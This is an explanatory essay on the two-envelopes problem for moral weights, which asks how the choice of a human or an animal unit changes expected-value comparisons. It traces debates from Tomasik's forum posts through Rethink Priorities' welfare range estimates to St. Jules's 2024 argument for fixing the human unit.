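# The two-envelopes problem for moral weights

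## How the problem arose: two envelopes, two elephants and a human (2009–2018)

A donor who can spare either one person or a flock of chickens from pain has to decide, explicitly or not, how much a chicken's pain counts relative to a person's. A moral weight is a number for how much one being's welfare counts relative to that of a reference being, usually a human with a weight of 1. Many estimates start from the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst welfare a being can have at a time. If a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them, then the chicken's moral weight is 0.1.

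Nobody knows moral weights with any confidence. The usual way to act on uncertain numbers is to take the expected value, which is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with an even chance of paying $10 or nothing has an expected value of $5. If we average moral weights this way, the result depends on a seemingly minor choice of unit, meaning whose welfare counts as 1 under every hypothesis.

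Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts 1/100 as much.

| Whose welfare counts as 1 | Value of the other if they are equal (50%) | Value of the other if the chicken counts 1/100 (50%) | Expected value of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | chicken = 1 | chicken = 0.01 | chicken = 0.505 |
| Chicken | human = 1 | human = 100 | human = 50.5 |

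In the first row, which uses the human unit, a chicken is worth about half a human. In the second row, a human is worth 50.5 chickens, so a chicken is worth about 0.02 of a human. The hypotheses and probabilities are the same in both rows, yet the answers differ by a factor of about 25. They also support opposite choices if a donor can help either one human or ten chickens. Helping the chickens is worth more in the human unit, by 5.05 to 1, while helping the human is worth more in the chicken unit, by 50.5 to 10.

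The two rows disagree because the average of a ratio is not the reciprocal of the average of the inverse ratio. Write C for the value of the chicken's welfare, H for the human's and E for an expected value. Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, then gives

E[C/H] ≥ 1 / E[H/C],

with equality only if the ratio is certain. The curve in question is 1/x, which climbs without limit as x shrinks towards zero. In the human unit, the hypothesis that chickens count 1/100 adds a mere 0.005 to the total, so nearly all of the 0.505 comes from the hypothesis of equality. Turn the ratios over and the 1/100 becomes 100, which supplies 50 of the 50.5. The gap therefore widens as the hypotheses move apart. Had the second hypothesis put the chicken at 1/2, the two answers would have been 0.75 and 0.67, and few people would have worried. At 1/1,000 they would have been about 0.5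 and 0.002.

### The envelopes

The problem is named after an older puzzle in decision theory. Someone puts a sum of money in one envelope and twice as much in another, then shuffles them. A player picks envelope A and, before opening it, may switch to envelope B. Let x be the amount in A. Envelope B then holds either 2x or x/2, each with probability 1/2, so its expected value seems to be ½ · 2x + ½ · x/2 = 1.25x, which implies that the player should switch. But the same reasoning starting from envelope B gives A the higher expected value, and nothing in the set-up distinguishes the two envelopes.

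The standard diagnosis is that x stands for a different amount of money in each case. Derek Shiller's *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* (2024) illustrates this with envelopes holding $10 and $20. Switching gains one x if the player has the $10 and loses half an x if the player has the $20. The gain and the loss are both $10, even though gaining one x or losing half an x at even odds sounds like a good bet.

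Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, explains the mistake in terms of decision rules. The ratio B/A does have an expected value of 1.25, but an expected ratio above 1 is not a reason to take B. A unit can vary without causing this mistake. If each envelope is measured as a share of the total, A holds 1/3 or 2/3 and B holds the rest. Both average 1/2, which is the right answer, even though the player does not know the total. The total is a safe unit because its expected size is the same whether A is the smaller envelope or the larger one, whereas the expected content of A is higher when A is the larger.

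Ackermans generalizes this into a condition and proves that it is sufficient. If the possibilities are split into cases within which the ratios are constant, dividing both options by some quantity does not change how they compare, provided that quantity has the same non-zero expected value in every case.

For the chicken and the human, the cases are the two hypotheses about their ratio. By this condition, the human unit is safe if human welfare has the same expected worth under both hypotheses, and the chicken unit is safe if chicken welfare does. The two units cannot both be safe, because the ratio differs between the hypotheses. With envelopes, we can check whether a unit is safe by counting dollars. It is much less clear what common measure, if any, we could use for a human and a chicken.

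### From a wager on insects to two elephants

The moral version began on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. Tomasik (2009), in *Sentience and brain size*, asked whether the capacity to suffer grows with the size of the brain. The answer mattered because insects are so numerous; he put their number at 10^18. If they have a 10% chance of being sentient and suffer 1/1,000 as intensely as humans, they still count for as much as 10^14 humans. But someone unsure of the 1/1,000 should not rely on that figure alone. If they assign a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that insects suffer at least half as much as humans, the expected ratio is at least 0.1, a hundred times higher, so even a modest chance that insects suffer nearly as much as humans is enough for insects to dominate the calculation.

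That July a forum member writing as DanielLC reversed the wager by changing the unit. Tomasik had calculated the expected intensity of a chicken's consciousness, counting a human's as 1. If consciousness is all-or-nothing, the chicken also has 1; if it comes in degrees, the chicken has perhaps 0.1. With P as the probability that consciousness is all-or-nothing, the chicken's expected intensity is P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0.1. DanielLC did the same calculation with an insect as the unit. The chicken then has 1 if consciousness is all-or-nothing and perhaps 10 if it comes in degrees, so its expected intensity is P × 1 + (1 − P) × 10. The world contains more feeling under the all-or-nothing view when measured in human units, but more under the degrees view when measured in insect units. Tomasik first replied that one could pick either unit and stay with it. DanielLC asked how to pick. Tomasik conceded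 that he was stumped, and added that this looked like a special case of the wider problem of how to add up different value systems when unsure which to hold.

Four years later Carl Shulman, who also wrote on the forum, compared the problem to the two envelopes. This prompted Tomasik to try to rescue the original reasoning. In some versions of the puzzle, switching can be right once the player has looked inside the first envelope. Suppose the larger sum is equally likely to lie anywhere up to $1,000 and the player finds about $300. That is twice as likely to be the smaller sum as the larger, so switching is worth ⅔ · $600 + ⅓ · $150 = $450. Tomasik suggested that perhaps a human is like someone who has opened an envelope and found a lowish amount, because his own experience did not seem vastly important compared with how important he could imagine things being.

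In the thread, a member called utilitymonster pointed out that an insect with knowledge of its own life could use the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Shulman asked what the higher amount could have been. He argued that people judge their experiences against one another, which doesn't tell them the absolute quantity. Tomasik largely accepted both objections. The later defence of the human unit also starts from what humans know of their own experience, but uses that knowledge differently.

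In August 2013 Tomasik stated the problem in the form people still discuss. Two elephants and one human are about to suffer temporary pain, and a bystander can spare either the human or both elephants. An elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. There is a 50% chance that all individuals count equally and a 50% chance that they count in proportion to their number of neurons.

Start with the human at 1. If individuals count equally, the two elephants are worth 2; if neurons decide, they are worth 2 × ¼ = ½. The average is 5/4, so the bystander should help the elephants. Now start with the pair of elephants at 1. The human is worth ½ on the first hypothesis and 2 on the second. The average is again 5/4, and the bystander should help the human. Whichever the bystander was about to choose, the other looks better by 5/4 to 1. (One human and ten chickens in the running example form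 the same kind of pair, at 5.05 to 1 each way.)

Tomasik took the one-quarter figure from an old, mistaken estimate that elephants have 23 billion neurons, against 85 billion for humans. He later kept it only so that the arithmetic would still work. A better count puts elephants at 257 billion neurons, 98% of them in the cerebellum.

### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

Tomasik turned the thread's material into an essay, which he kept revising until 2018. Its central claim is that the puzzle can be solved for empirical uncertainty but not for moral uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is about facts, such as how intensely a chicken feels pain, while moral uncertainty is about what matters and how much, given all the facts.

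He illustrates the empirical kind with someone who has already settled what to value. This person measures pleasure by the number of neurons firing per second in certain precisely specified brain regions, and wants to create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. Scientists have studied the human brain well enough to assign the human a value of 1. They know less about elephants, so the pair could be worth either ½ or 2, with equal probability. Firings per second are a common unit, like dollars in the envelopes problem, so the expected values can be compared directly, and they are 1.25 for the elephants and 1 for the human. Switching from the human to the elephants has an equal chance of losing 0.5 or gaining 1, for an expected gain of 0.25, and switching back has an expected loss of 0.25. Fixing the elephants' value at 1 and recalculating would be an error, because their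 firing rate is the unknown quantity. If scientists had studied elephants thoroughly and humans hardly at all, the human could have had the higher expected value, but that is not a paradox, because the evidence would have been different.

The moral kind involves two utility functions, meaning two rules that assign a number to each outcome according to how good it is. Call them f1 and f2, and give each a probability of 50%. On f1 the human is worth 1 and the two elephants ½. On f2 the human is worth 1 and the elephants 2. Averaging gives 1.25 for the elephants and 1 for the human, exactly as before. But a utility function records only which outcomes are better and how the differences between them compare. Multiply every number in f1 by 1,000 and a person who followed it would act no differently. The averages, though, become

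- human: ½ · 1,000 + ½ · 1 = 500.5
- two elephants: ½ · 500 + ½ · 2 = 251

and the human wins. A large enough multiplier on either function lets it decide the result, and neither function contains anything that fixes the multiplier. Writing 1 for the human in both was already a choice of scale. Tomasik's advice was to stop whenever one feels tempted to average over moral weights that differ for moral reasons. If a chicken may count 2/3 as much as a human or 1/10 as much, the expected weight of 0.38 conceals an arbitrary assumption. (With the chicken as the unit, the same two views give 0.17.)

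Much therefore depends on whether the uncertainty about a chicken or an insect is moral or empirical. Tomasik's companion essay, *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, treats the weighting of brains as a moral question with no right answer. On his account, people decide how to measure "amount of conscious emotion" according to which features of a mind they find compelling. He found considerations both for and against giving larger brains more weight. Bigger brains carry out more operations in parallel, and each half of a surgically divided human brain can work independently, which suggests that a large brain contains more of whatever matters. But an animal acts as a single agent however small it is. Stubbing a toe may excite more neural tissue in a person than a fatal shock does in a fruit fly, even though the person barely minds and the shock is the worst thing that could happen to the fly.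 In Tomasik's view, a neuroscientist who knew every relevant fact about both brains would still have to choose how to weight them. Shiller and Michael St. Jules replied in 2024 that most of the uncertainty is empirical.

In the 2013 thread, Shulman proposed giving some value X to each organism and some value Y to each small neural structure, then adding them. With a million structures and X = Y = 1, a single large brain is worth 1,000,001, and a million separate one-structure minds are worth 2,000,000. When the divisions compared are less extreme, the number of structures determines almost all of the total value. Tomasik replied that setting X equal to Y had decided the matter in advance. For the number of organisms to matter comparably, X would have to be about as many times larger than Y as there are structures in an average brain. Someone certain of the ratio between X and Y avoids the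 two-envelopes problem, but it returns for someone unsure whether X is 1 or 10^100, because the case with the huge X dominates if Y is held fixed and the other case dominates if X is held fixed.

The problem can also arise with only one species. Tomasik describes a man, Jim, who has a mostly pleasant life and then dies painfully of cancer. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's happiness outweighed his suffering by ten to one, and a utilitarian who gives priority to suffering thinks the reverse. If both agree on the value of his happiness, the first values the happiness and suffering at +10 and −1, the second values them at +10 and −100, and the average value of Jim's life is well below zero. If they agree on the value of his suffering instead, the second utilitarian's values become +0.1 and −1, and the average is positive.

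### Theories treated like people

Economists and philosophers already knew this obstacle as the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. We can learn from Ann's choices that she prefers tea to coffee twice as strongly as she prefers coffee to water. But we can't learn from them whether she likes tea more than Bob does, since doubling all her numbers would leave every choice the same. Tomasik observed that comparing two moral theories held by one person raises the same problem as comparing Ann with Bob. In the elephant case, if we halve the numbers of the theory on which individuals count equally and double those of the theory on which moral weight depends on neuron count, the expected values change from 5/4 for the elephants and 1 for the human to 1 for the elephants and 5/4 for the human. Taking the pair of elephants as the unit gives exactly the same figures, because choosing a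 unit means choosing how large each theory's numbers are relative to the other's.

Proposals for comparing people can therefore be used to compare theories. The zero-one rule gives each person, or each theory, a score of 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Suppose the worst outcome is that all three individuals suffer and the best is that none does. If individuals count equally, helping the elephants scores 2/3 and helping the human scores 1/3. If they are weighted by neuron count, helping the elephants scores 1/3 and helping the human scores 2/3. Each option averages 1/2 across the two theories, so the bystander should be indifferent.

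Tomasik declined to adopt this rule in general, although it looks fair. Someone might be unsure whether only their own welfare matters or that of all animals on Earth. It is far easier to move one's own life some distance towards its best possible state than to move the whole animal kingdom as far, so the rule will tend to favour selfishness simply because egoism counts only one individual's welfare. It is also unclear whether the best possible state is the happiest life one's present brain allows or the life of a brain rebuilt to be enormous and permanently content.

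Another weakness of the zero-one rule is that a chicken's weight depends on how many chickens and humans are at stake. In the chicken example, a chicken counts for about 0.34 of a human when there is one of each, 0.1 when there are ten chickens and one human, and about 0.02 when there are a thousand chickens and one human. The weight approaches the value obtained by using a chicken as the unit as chickens come to dominate the population, and 0.505, the value obtained by using a human as the unit, as humans do. The relative numbers of chickens and humans therefore in effect determine the unit.

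DanielLC had already mentioned a related idea in the 2009 thread, which was to divide each hypothesis's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Tomasik replied with two possible worlds. In one, people only ever feel pinpricks and pleasant breezes. In the other, they go to paradise or burn at the stake. A button gives two people a breeze if the first world is real and burns one person if the second is. Equalising the spread of the two worlds would favour pressing the button, which he thought was plainly wrong. His example concerns uncertain facts, where the stakes really can be larger in one case than in the other, so it does not refute using the same procedure for rival moral theories. But it does mean that people must decide which kind of uncertainty is present before they can safely apply the procedure.

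Tomasik preferred a moral parliament, a way of acting under moral uncertainty in which theories bargain or share resources instead of being averaged. He pictured two factions in his own mind, one that gives a chicken 2/3 of a human's weight and one that gives it 1/10, each with a claim on part of his charitable effort. In the running example, one faction would count a chicken as much as a human and the other would count it 1/100 as much. Suppose the same money could help either one human or some number of chickens. If it could help more than a hundred chickens, both factions vote for the chickens. If it could help less than one (because helping chickens was that expensive), both vote for the human. In between they disagree, and the simplest bargain gives each faction half the budget.

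The arrangement works less well for the bystander, who has one button to press and nothing to divide. The factions would then need a lottery or a later decision to trade against. The arrangement also tells a donor how to split a budget without answering the original question of what a chicken is worth.

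## The problem enters decisions about money (2018–2023)

A divided budget suits a donor rich enough to pursue several aims at once, such as Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that funded both global health work and campaigns for farmed animals. In 2018 its head, Holden Karnofsky, explained how it planned to choose between "worldviews", his term for sets of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. An animal-inclusive worldview gave most fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of the moral weight of a human, while a human-centric one gave them effectively none. Karnofsky took the human-centric view seriously because people may have special obligations to humans and may reasonably distrust explicit estimates of moral weight that rest largely on ignorance, though he did not think the evidence could justify confidence that animals lack consciousness.

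The obvious procedure is to give each worldview a probability and take the expected weight. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that chickens count 1% as much as humans, and a 50% chance that they count for nothing, would give chickens an expected weight of 0.5%. Helping 300,000 chickens is then worth as much as helping 1,500 humans, so it is better than helping 1,000 humans. Helping 100,000 chickens is worse, because it is worth only as much as helping 500.

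### Two methods and a divided budget

That calculation, which Karnofsky called comparison method A, measures value in human units. Comparison method B measures it in improved chicken lives. In those units, a human is worth fewer than 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view.

His own hypothetical prices show how much the two methods differ. Suppose $1 improves 1,000 chicken-years and $500 improves one human year by an equivalent amount. Under method A, a 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view means a chicken counts for at least 0.1% of a human. A dollar spent on chickens is then worth one improved human year, or 500 times what it achieves when spent on humans. Under method B, if we take "astronomical" to mean a billion, a 10% credence in the human-centric view makes a human worth at least 100 million chickens. Spending $500 on humans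 then does 200 times as much good as spending it on chickens. In both cases, the view with only 10% credence determines where the money does more good. If the human-centric view gives chickens a weight of exactly zero, method B makes a human infinitely valuable in chicken units, so any credence above zero in that view is enough to favor spending on humans.

Karnofsky found method A more intuitive because it implies that more is at stake overall if the animal-inclusive view is true, presumably since that view keeps the value of humans and adds the value of animals. But he saw no clear principle for choosing A over B, and he acknowledged that the two views might measure value in different units with no conversion rate between them. Tomasik had reached much the same position about moral uncertainty.

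Karnofsky had further doubts about averaging that a better unit would not remove. If people hold the human-centric view because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight, then including that view in an explicit estimate assumes they are wrong. He also imagined a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million, which is 1,000 times better than the usual human-centred grant in his example. At a chicken weight of 0.5%, the treatment is less than half as good as spending the money on hens, so a strict maximiser would turn it down. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

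His alternative was worldview diversification, in which a funder divides its capital among worldviews and spends each share by that worldview's standards. Dividing the money this way doesn't require a conversion rate between chickens and humans. The simplest version splits the money equally, as if between two people with incompatible goals, and Karnofsky called it "blunt and unprincipled". He hoped to improve on it by allowing trades between worldviews, so that more money went to whichever had unusually good opportunities.

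This avoids the choice between A and B only at the top level. Someone still has to set the shares, which Karnofsky expected to depend on credences and many judgement calls. Whoever spends the animal-inclusive share also has to compare chickens with fish, which again requires choosing a unit.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had studied animal consciousness for the same funder, ran into the problem when he tried to estimate the moral weights of different species. In *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (2018), he set the human weight at 1 and guessed at ranges that someone with certain intuitions might find plausible: 0.00005 to 10 for a chicken, 0.0005 to 3.5 for a pig and 0.000001 to 20 for a fruit fly. The low ends allow for the possibility that feeling is much fainter in simpler brains, and the high ends for the possibility that small animals feel more intensely, or experience things faster and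 so have more moments of feeling per minute.

Muehlhauser warned against multiplying a best guess from such a range by the probability that the animal matters at all and by the number of animals helped, because of two-envelope effects. His ranges are so wide that the result depends heavily on the unit. If the two ends of the chicken range are equally likely, averaging in human units makes a chicken worth 5 humans, while averaging in chicken units makes it worth 0.0001 of a human. Vasco Grilo, a frequent writer on these estimates, later fitted probability distributions to the ranges and got mean weights close to or above 1 for the species listed. Muehlhauser replied in 2022 that he had made the numbers up and that it would not be hard to produce better ones.

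### Many models, with the human at 1 in each

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to improve on earlier work with its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to October 2022. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project, which covered 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. The team assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Under these assumptions, an animal's moral weight depends on how intense its best and worst feelings are compared with a human's.

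There is no agreed way to measure that intensity, so the team reasoned from what pleasure and pain might be for, such as guiding decisions or helping an animal learn. On that basis, they listed about a hundred traits that could indicate a greater capacity for pleasure and pain, including parental care and reversal learning (the ability to stop one rewarded behaviour and switch to another). Reviewers then searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species.

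Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned these judgements into numbers. If reviewers thought that a chicken "likely" had a trait, the program drew a probability between 0.75 and 1 and gave the simulated chicken the trait with that probability. Traits with no evidence either way counted as absent. After 10,000 such simulations, each model converted the traits into a score by its own formula. One formula adds them up, for instance, and another cubes the total. The program then divided the animal's score by the human score, on the assumption that humans have every trait. As a simplified example, an animal with 60% of the traits would get 0.6 from the first formula and 0.216 from the second. The human gets 1 from both, so the models differ only in the animal's number. The team then adjusted the results for how fast the animal may experience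 time and for the probability that it is sentient.

The team built twelve models. It left out one that made all species equal, because critics could accuse it of favouring animals. It also left out one for lack of data and two that required assumptions beyond those of the project. The final estimates give equal weight to each of nine models. Eight are simulated, including a simplified one added later, and the ninth sets an animal's welfare range equal to the ratio of its neuron count to a human's.

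*Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer 2023) gives chickens a median welfare range of 0.332, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. Duffy gives a median of 0.327 for the same nine models, a difference small enough to come from the randomness of the simulations, and 0.368 without the neuron model. Calculating an expected value requires the mean rather than the median. The two are almost identical for chickens, but for shrimp the mean is 0.19 and the median is 0.029. Fischer stressed that the welfare range compares the strongest feelings of the two species at a given moment and leaves out how long they live, so 0.332 does not mean that three chickens equal one person.

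The neuron model's effect on the average depends on the unit. The model values a chicken at 0.0024 of a human, so a human is worth about 410 chickens. In human units, including the model lowered the chicken's mean from 0.368 to 0.326, or by about a ninth. Suppose for simplicity that the other eight models all give 0.368, and take the average again with the chicken's value fixed at 1. A human is then worth about 48 chickens on average, which puts a chicken at about 0.02 of a human. The neuron model now accounts for nearly all of the result, although its probability hasn't changed.

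### The elephant and the fly

In November 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum used the project's estimates to argue that campaigns against cages for hens did roughly 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. It urged the funder to shift most of its spending on near-term causes to animals. Emily Oehlsen, who led the funder's grants for global health and wellbeing, replied that her own estimate of the gap was within a factor of ten. The funder used lower weights than Rethink Priorities did, based partly on Muehlhauser's work, but Oehlsen attributed the difference between the two estimates to other assumptions as well. The funder judged human and animal grants against separate thresholds, and she was unsure whether it should try to equalise returns across the two.

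Carl Shulman, who had first compared the problem to the two envelopes a decade earlier, joined the discussion to explain why the project had not moved him. He thought that fixing the value of a human had determined its conclusion in advance. As an illustration, he said that when something good or bad happens to an elephant, its brain may adjust millions of times as many neural computations as a fruit fly's does. He thought it at least plausible that moral weight grows with the number of computations adjusted.

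Suppose there is a 1% chance that an elephant counts a million times as much as a fly, and a 99% chance that the two count equally.

- With the fly at 1, the elephant is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 10,000 flies.
- With the elephant at 1, the fly is worth 0.01 × 0.000001 + 0.99 × 1, or about 0.99 of an elephant.

Even if the million-to-one ratio has a 99% chance of being right, a fly's expected weight is still 0.01 when the elephant is the unit, and flies outnumber elephants by far more than a hundred to one. Shulman added that the same argument would let thermostat-like programs or single neurons outweigh insects (some people suggest that even a thermostat is conscious), and that one could then repeat it for single electrons.

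Shulman called the project's conclusions "predetermined", which is too strong for some of its results. The evidence on traits still gives pigs a much higher median (0.515) than silkworms (0.002), and Shulman agreed that learning what insects can do might rightly change how people rank animals. But his charge holds for the comparison with humans. When weights are measured in human units, the lowest weight a hypothesis can give an animal is zero, however much more important it makes humans, so the animal's overall weight stays close to what the other hypotheses give it. The effect is modest for chickens and enormous for shrimp and flies. Shulman still favoured more animal welfare grants at the margin because so few other funders made them.

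Shulman also worried about minds much larger than a human's. An AI might direct billions of robot bodies as one unified mind, or the same robots might run the same computations separately. If each mind counts about equally, joining them destroys almost all the welfare at stake. Shulman would not accept that the unified mind had a billionth of the welfare of the separate ones combined, and he was wary even of giving it a half or a tenth. Someone who discounted it that way might assign the painful work to large integrated minds and the pleasant work to tiny ones, and cause a moral catastrophe. Michael St. Jules, who had worked on the project, answered that in animal brains everything of value seems to happen after most of the information has come together, and only once or a few times. Extra neurons doing the same job would not obviously add welfare. He granted that designers could build an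 AI with many separate feeling parts.

St. Jules also put the probability of Shulman's hypothesis about neural adjustments below 0.1%, arguing that such adjustments happen unconsciously. That low probability doesn't resolve the example on its own, because with the fly's value fixed at 1, a 0.1% chance of a million-to-one ratio still makes the elephant worth about 1,000 flies in expectation. His second reply was that even if the hypothesis were true, value would probably grow much more slowly than the number of adjustments.

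Fischer replied for the project that more neurons might make more intense feelings possible, but they might also make an animal more intelligent, and an intelligent animal may have less need of intense pain to keep it out of trouble. On some hypotheses, the fly therefore feels more than the elephant. Taking all the hypotheses into account, he thought the expected gap between the two might be a factor of hundreds or thousands, but perhaps not of 100,000 or a million. He added that everyone should want a method that avoids being "mugged" by whichever improbable hypothesis posits the largest difference. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting a very improbable hypothesis decide a matter because vastly more would be at stake if it were true. Fischer conceded that Shulman had raised significant concerns about averaging across different scales of value.

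Opposite hypotheses do not cancel out in these averages, however. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the elephant counts a million times as much as the fly, a 1% chance of the reverse, and a 98% chance that they count equally. The elephant is still worth about 10,000 flies when the fly's weight is set at 1, but the fly is now worth about 10,000 elephants when the elephant's weight is set at 1. Using humans as the unit therefore protects against fanaticism in only one direction. It limits the influence of hypotheses that humans matter enormously more than animals, but not the influence of hypotheses that some animal matters enormously more than humans.

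### Averaging by multiplication

Grilo proposed to remove the dependence on the unit by changing the average. He gave a weight of 1/12 to a neuron-based estimate, on which a human is worth 389 chickens, and 11/12 to the project's median of 0.332. The ordinary average puts a chicken at 0.305 in the human unit and 0.0284 in the chicken unit. He then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together after raising each to the power of its probability:

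(1/389)^(1/12) × 0.332^(11/12) ≈ 0.22.

Inverting every ratio also inverts the geometric mean, so both units now give 0.22. The weights in this example are slightly off, because the project used nine models rather than twelve and its median already includes neuron counts. Giving the neuron model a weight of 1/9 and using a ratio of 0.368 for the rest gives 0.21, so the correction makes little difference.

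Shulman objected with a case where the answer is known. He compared the mass of one person with the mass of all humanity on twelve measures, eleven of them versions of mass per head and the twelfth total mass. The first eleven give a ratio of 1 and the twelfth gives about 8 billion, so the geometric mean is the twelfth root of 8 billion, which is less than 7. This would mean that humanity weighs only about seven times as much as one person. Grilo answered that nobody would give those measures equal weight, since we know that masses add up, whereas we do not know which model of welfare is right.

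That answers the example as Shulman stated it, but the problem remains when the uncertainty is genuine. A ticket with a 1/12 chance of $8 billion and an 11/12 chance of $1 has a geometric mean of under $7 and an expected value of about $670 million. St. Jules pointed out that the geometric mean does not in general track expected value, which is what someone trying to do the most good in expectation wants to know. The geometric mean also fails in Karnofsky's original case. It is fanatical in its own way, because a hypothesis that gives chickens a weight of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however improbable that hypothesis is.

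Shiller, who defended the project at length in 2024, argued that ratios alone contain too little information. Suppose we learn that a donation to one charity is equally likely to do ten times as much good as a donation to a second, or half as much. If we are sure that the first charity does 10 units of good, the second does either 1 or 20, for an average of 10.5, and we should choose the second. If we are sure that the second does 10 units, the first does either 100 or 5, for an average of 52.5, and we should choose the first. The geometric mean of the two ratios is about 2.2 in favour of the first charity in both cases, although the second is the better choice in one of them.

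## The case for fixing the human unit (2024)

Shiller's two charities are easy to compare once we know whose results are certain. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (February 2024), Michael St. Jules argued that humans have something equally certain in their own experience and should use it as the unit. He published it after leaving Rethink Priorities. Until about December 2023, he had been very sceptical of intertheoretic comparisons, which state how much value under one theory equals a given amount under another. Some of the material came from a piece he had meant to write against using them for moral weights. He credited Shiller and the philosopher Adam Shriver with the idea of starting from what we experience directly.

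### Starting from one's own pain

People who burn a hand don't need a theory of consciousness to know that the pain is bad. If neuroscientists found that pleasure depends on something other than dopamine or serotonin, or that the human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, the pain would matter just as much as before. St. Jules compares this to the discovery that water is H2O, which didn't change how important water is to human life.

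Theories of consciousness differ on what experience is. Global workspace theory identifies it with information that the brain makes widely available to its own parts, and integrated information theory with the degree to which a system forms a unified whole. Neither theory provides a way to convert an amount of pain under one into an amount under the other. Rival measures of a feeling's intensity, such as the number of active neurons or the number of smallest differences a creature can notice, have the same problem. But people devised all these theories to explain the same human feelings. St. Jules therefore holds the badness of the burn constant under every theory and lets the estimates for chickens vary.

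On this account, most of the uncertainty about a chicken's moral weight is empirical. We know what we care about because we have felt it, and we want to know whether chickens feel it too and how strongly. St. Jules found the same reasoning in an earlier report by Muehlhauser, who described spraining an ankle at soccer and noticing nothing for five seconds before the pain arrived. He hoped fish felt nothing like that pain, and he was not sure he cared if an injured fish had only what he had during those five seconds. He could ask whether fish felt what he had felt without knowing what pain is.

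St. Jules gives the analogy of people who know all about liquid water but are unsure whether ice is the same substance. If they learned that it was, they would conclude that the world contained more water than they had thought, but they would have no reason to change their estimate of the liquid part. In the same way, learning that chickens suffer as we do would add to the suffering we know about and leave our own as it was. Fixing the chicken unit wrongly changes the value of human suffering instead. In the running example, it makes human pain 100 times worse if chickens count 1/100 as much as humans than if they count equally, although the person in pain would notice no difference.

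If St. Jules is right, human welfare has the same worth under both hypotheses, which is the condition Ackermans gives for a safe unit. A chicken is then worth 0.505 of a human, and the figure of 50.5 chickens per human is the same kind of mistake as switching envelopes. The unit doesn't have to be precise from the start. In a later comment, St. Jules pointed out that the gram was originally the mass of a cubic centimetre of pure water at the temperature of melting ice. People could have started with a looser definition that left out the purity and temperature, then tightened it as they learned more.

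He also objected that the chicken unit leads to a division by zero if there is any chance that chickens feel nothing, as in Karnofsky's method B. One way to avoid this is to average the chicken's weight over the empirical possibilities before dividing. With Karnofsky's average of 0.005, a human is then worth 200 chickens, but this is just the reciprocal of the human-unit answer.

The objection about zero is weaker than the argument from experience. It doesn't apply when the lowest hypothesized weight for chickens is tiny but above zero, and the two units already give very different results in such cases. St. Jules also acknowledged that humans, or any particular kind of human welfare, might not matter, which would create the same problem for the human unit.

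### A pain, a preference and a duty

The two-envelopes problem can arise even within human welfare. That welfare may include pleasure, the absence of pain, getting what one wants, and having one's considered judgements about one's life respected. Suppose a particular pain is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as a particular preference. Whichever we fix at 1, the other is worth 1.25 on average, as with the human and the two elephants.

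St. Jules thought the problem could arise even between two pains, since he was unsure how bad some of his own had been relative to others and doubted that there was an exact answer. Duties, rights and special relationships add more things to compare. He therefore gave up a single human unit and proposed many reference points, each a specific experience or moral reason, usually a human one.

We first choose a reference point R, such as one particular burn, and fix its value at 1. Let H_R and C_R be the moral weights of a human and a chicken in that unit. Both may be uncertain, because a human life contains much besides burns. We calculate the expected value of each, then repeat the process for every other reference point.

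Suppose that a chicken is worth 0.3 of a human when the unit is a pain and 0.005 when it is a considered preference. Fifty chickens are then worth 15 humans by the first measure and a quarter of a human by the second, so a donor who can help either one human or fifty chickens gets opposite advice. If we knew how the two reference points compared, we could convert one into the other and add up the results. Where we don't, a chicken has a single weight relative to each reference point but may have none overall, and St. Jules would use a moral parliament or some other method that needs no exchange rate. Tomasik proposes the same remedy, but St. Jules applies it to a smaller part of the problem.

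This could still leave chickens with very little. St. Jules argued that they would probably keep a fair share under most reference points, and he used Karnofsky's figures to show how one can set a minimum. Assume that neither weight can be negative, and that whatever strength a moral reason reaches for a human, it has at least half the probability of reaching a hundredth of that strength for a chicken. If there is a 40% chance that a human's weight is at least 10, for example, there must be at least a 20% chance that the chicken's is at least 0.1. In general, for every positive x,

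P(C_R ≥ x/100) ≥ ½ · P(H_R ≥ x).

The expected value of a quantity that can't be negative is the area under a curve showing how likely it is to reach each level. The chicken's curve is at least half as high as the human's and at least a hundredth as wide, so its area is at least ½ × 1/100 of the human's:

E[C_R] ≥ 0.005 · E[H_R].

This compares two averages in the same unit, so it gives the same answer whether we value chickens relative to humans or humans relative to chickens. A chicken is worth at least 0.005 of a human, which means a human is worth at most 200 chickens.

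Whether the assumption holds depends on the reason in question, and it looks safest for pain. St. Jules asks us to imagine a broken bone or a burn that affects the same proportion of a chicken's pain nerves as of a person's, and gives at least a 5% chance that the chicken suffers about as intensely as the person. If that held for every intensity, the minimum would be near 0.05. He also notes that many measures of intensity can be read as proportions. If suffering depends on how much of a creature's attention a pain takes up, relative to the most it could take up, there is no obvious reason a human would suffer more.

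Preferences are harder. Some animals seem able to recognise their own bad states. Carey and Fry showed in 1995 that pigs trained to press a particular lever when a drug made them anxious also pressed it when they were anxious for other reasons. St. Jules knew of no such experiment on birds. Other researchers have warned that an animal might learn the response without being aware of the feeling.

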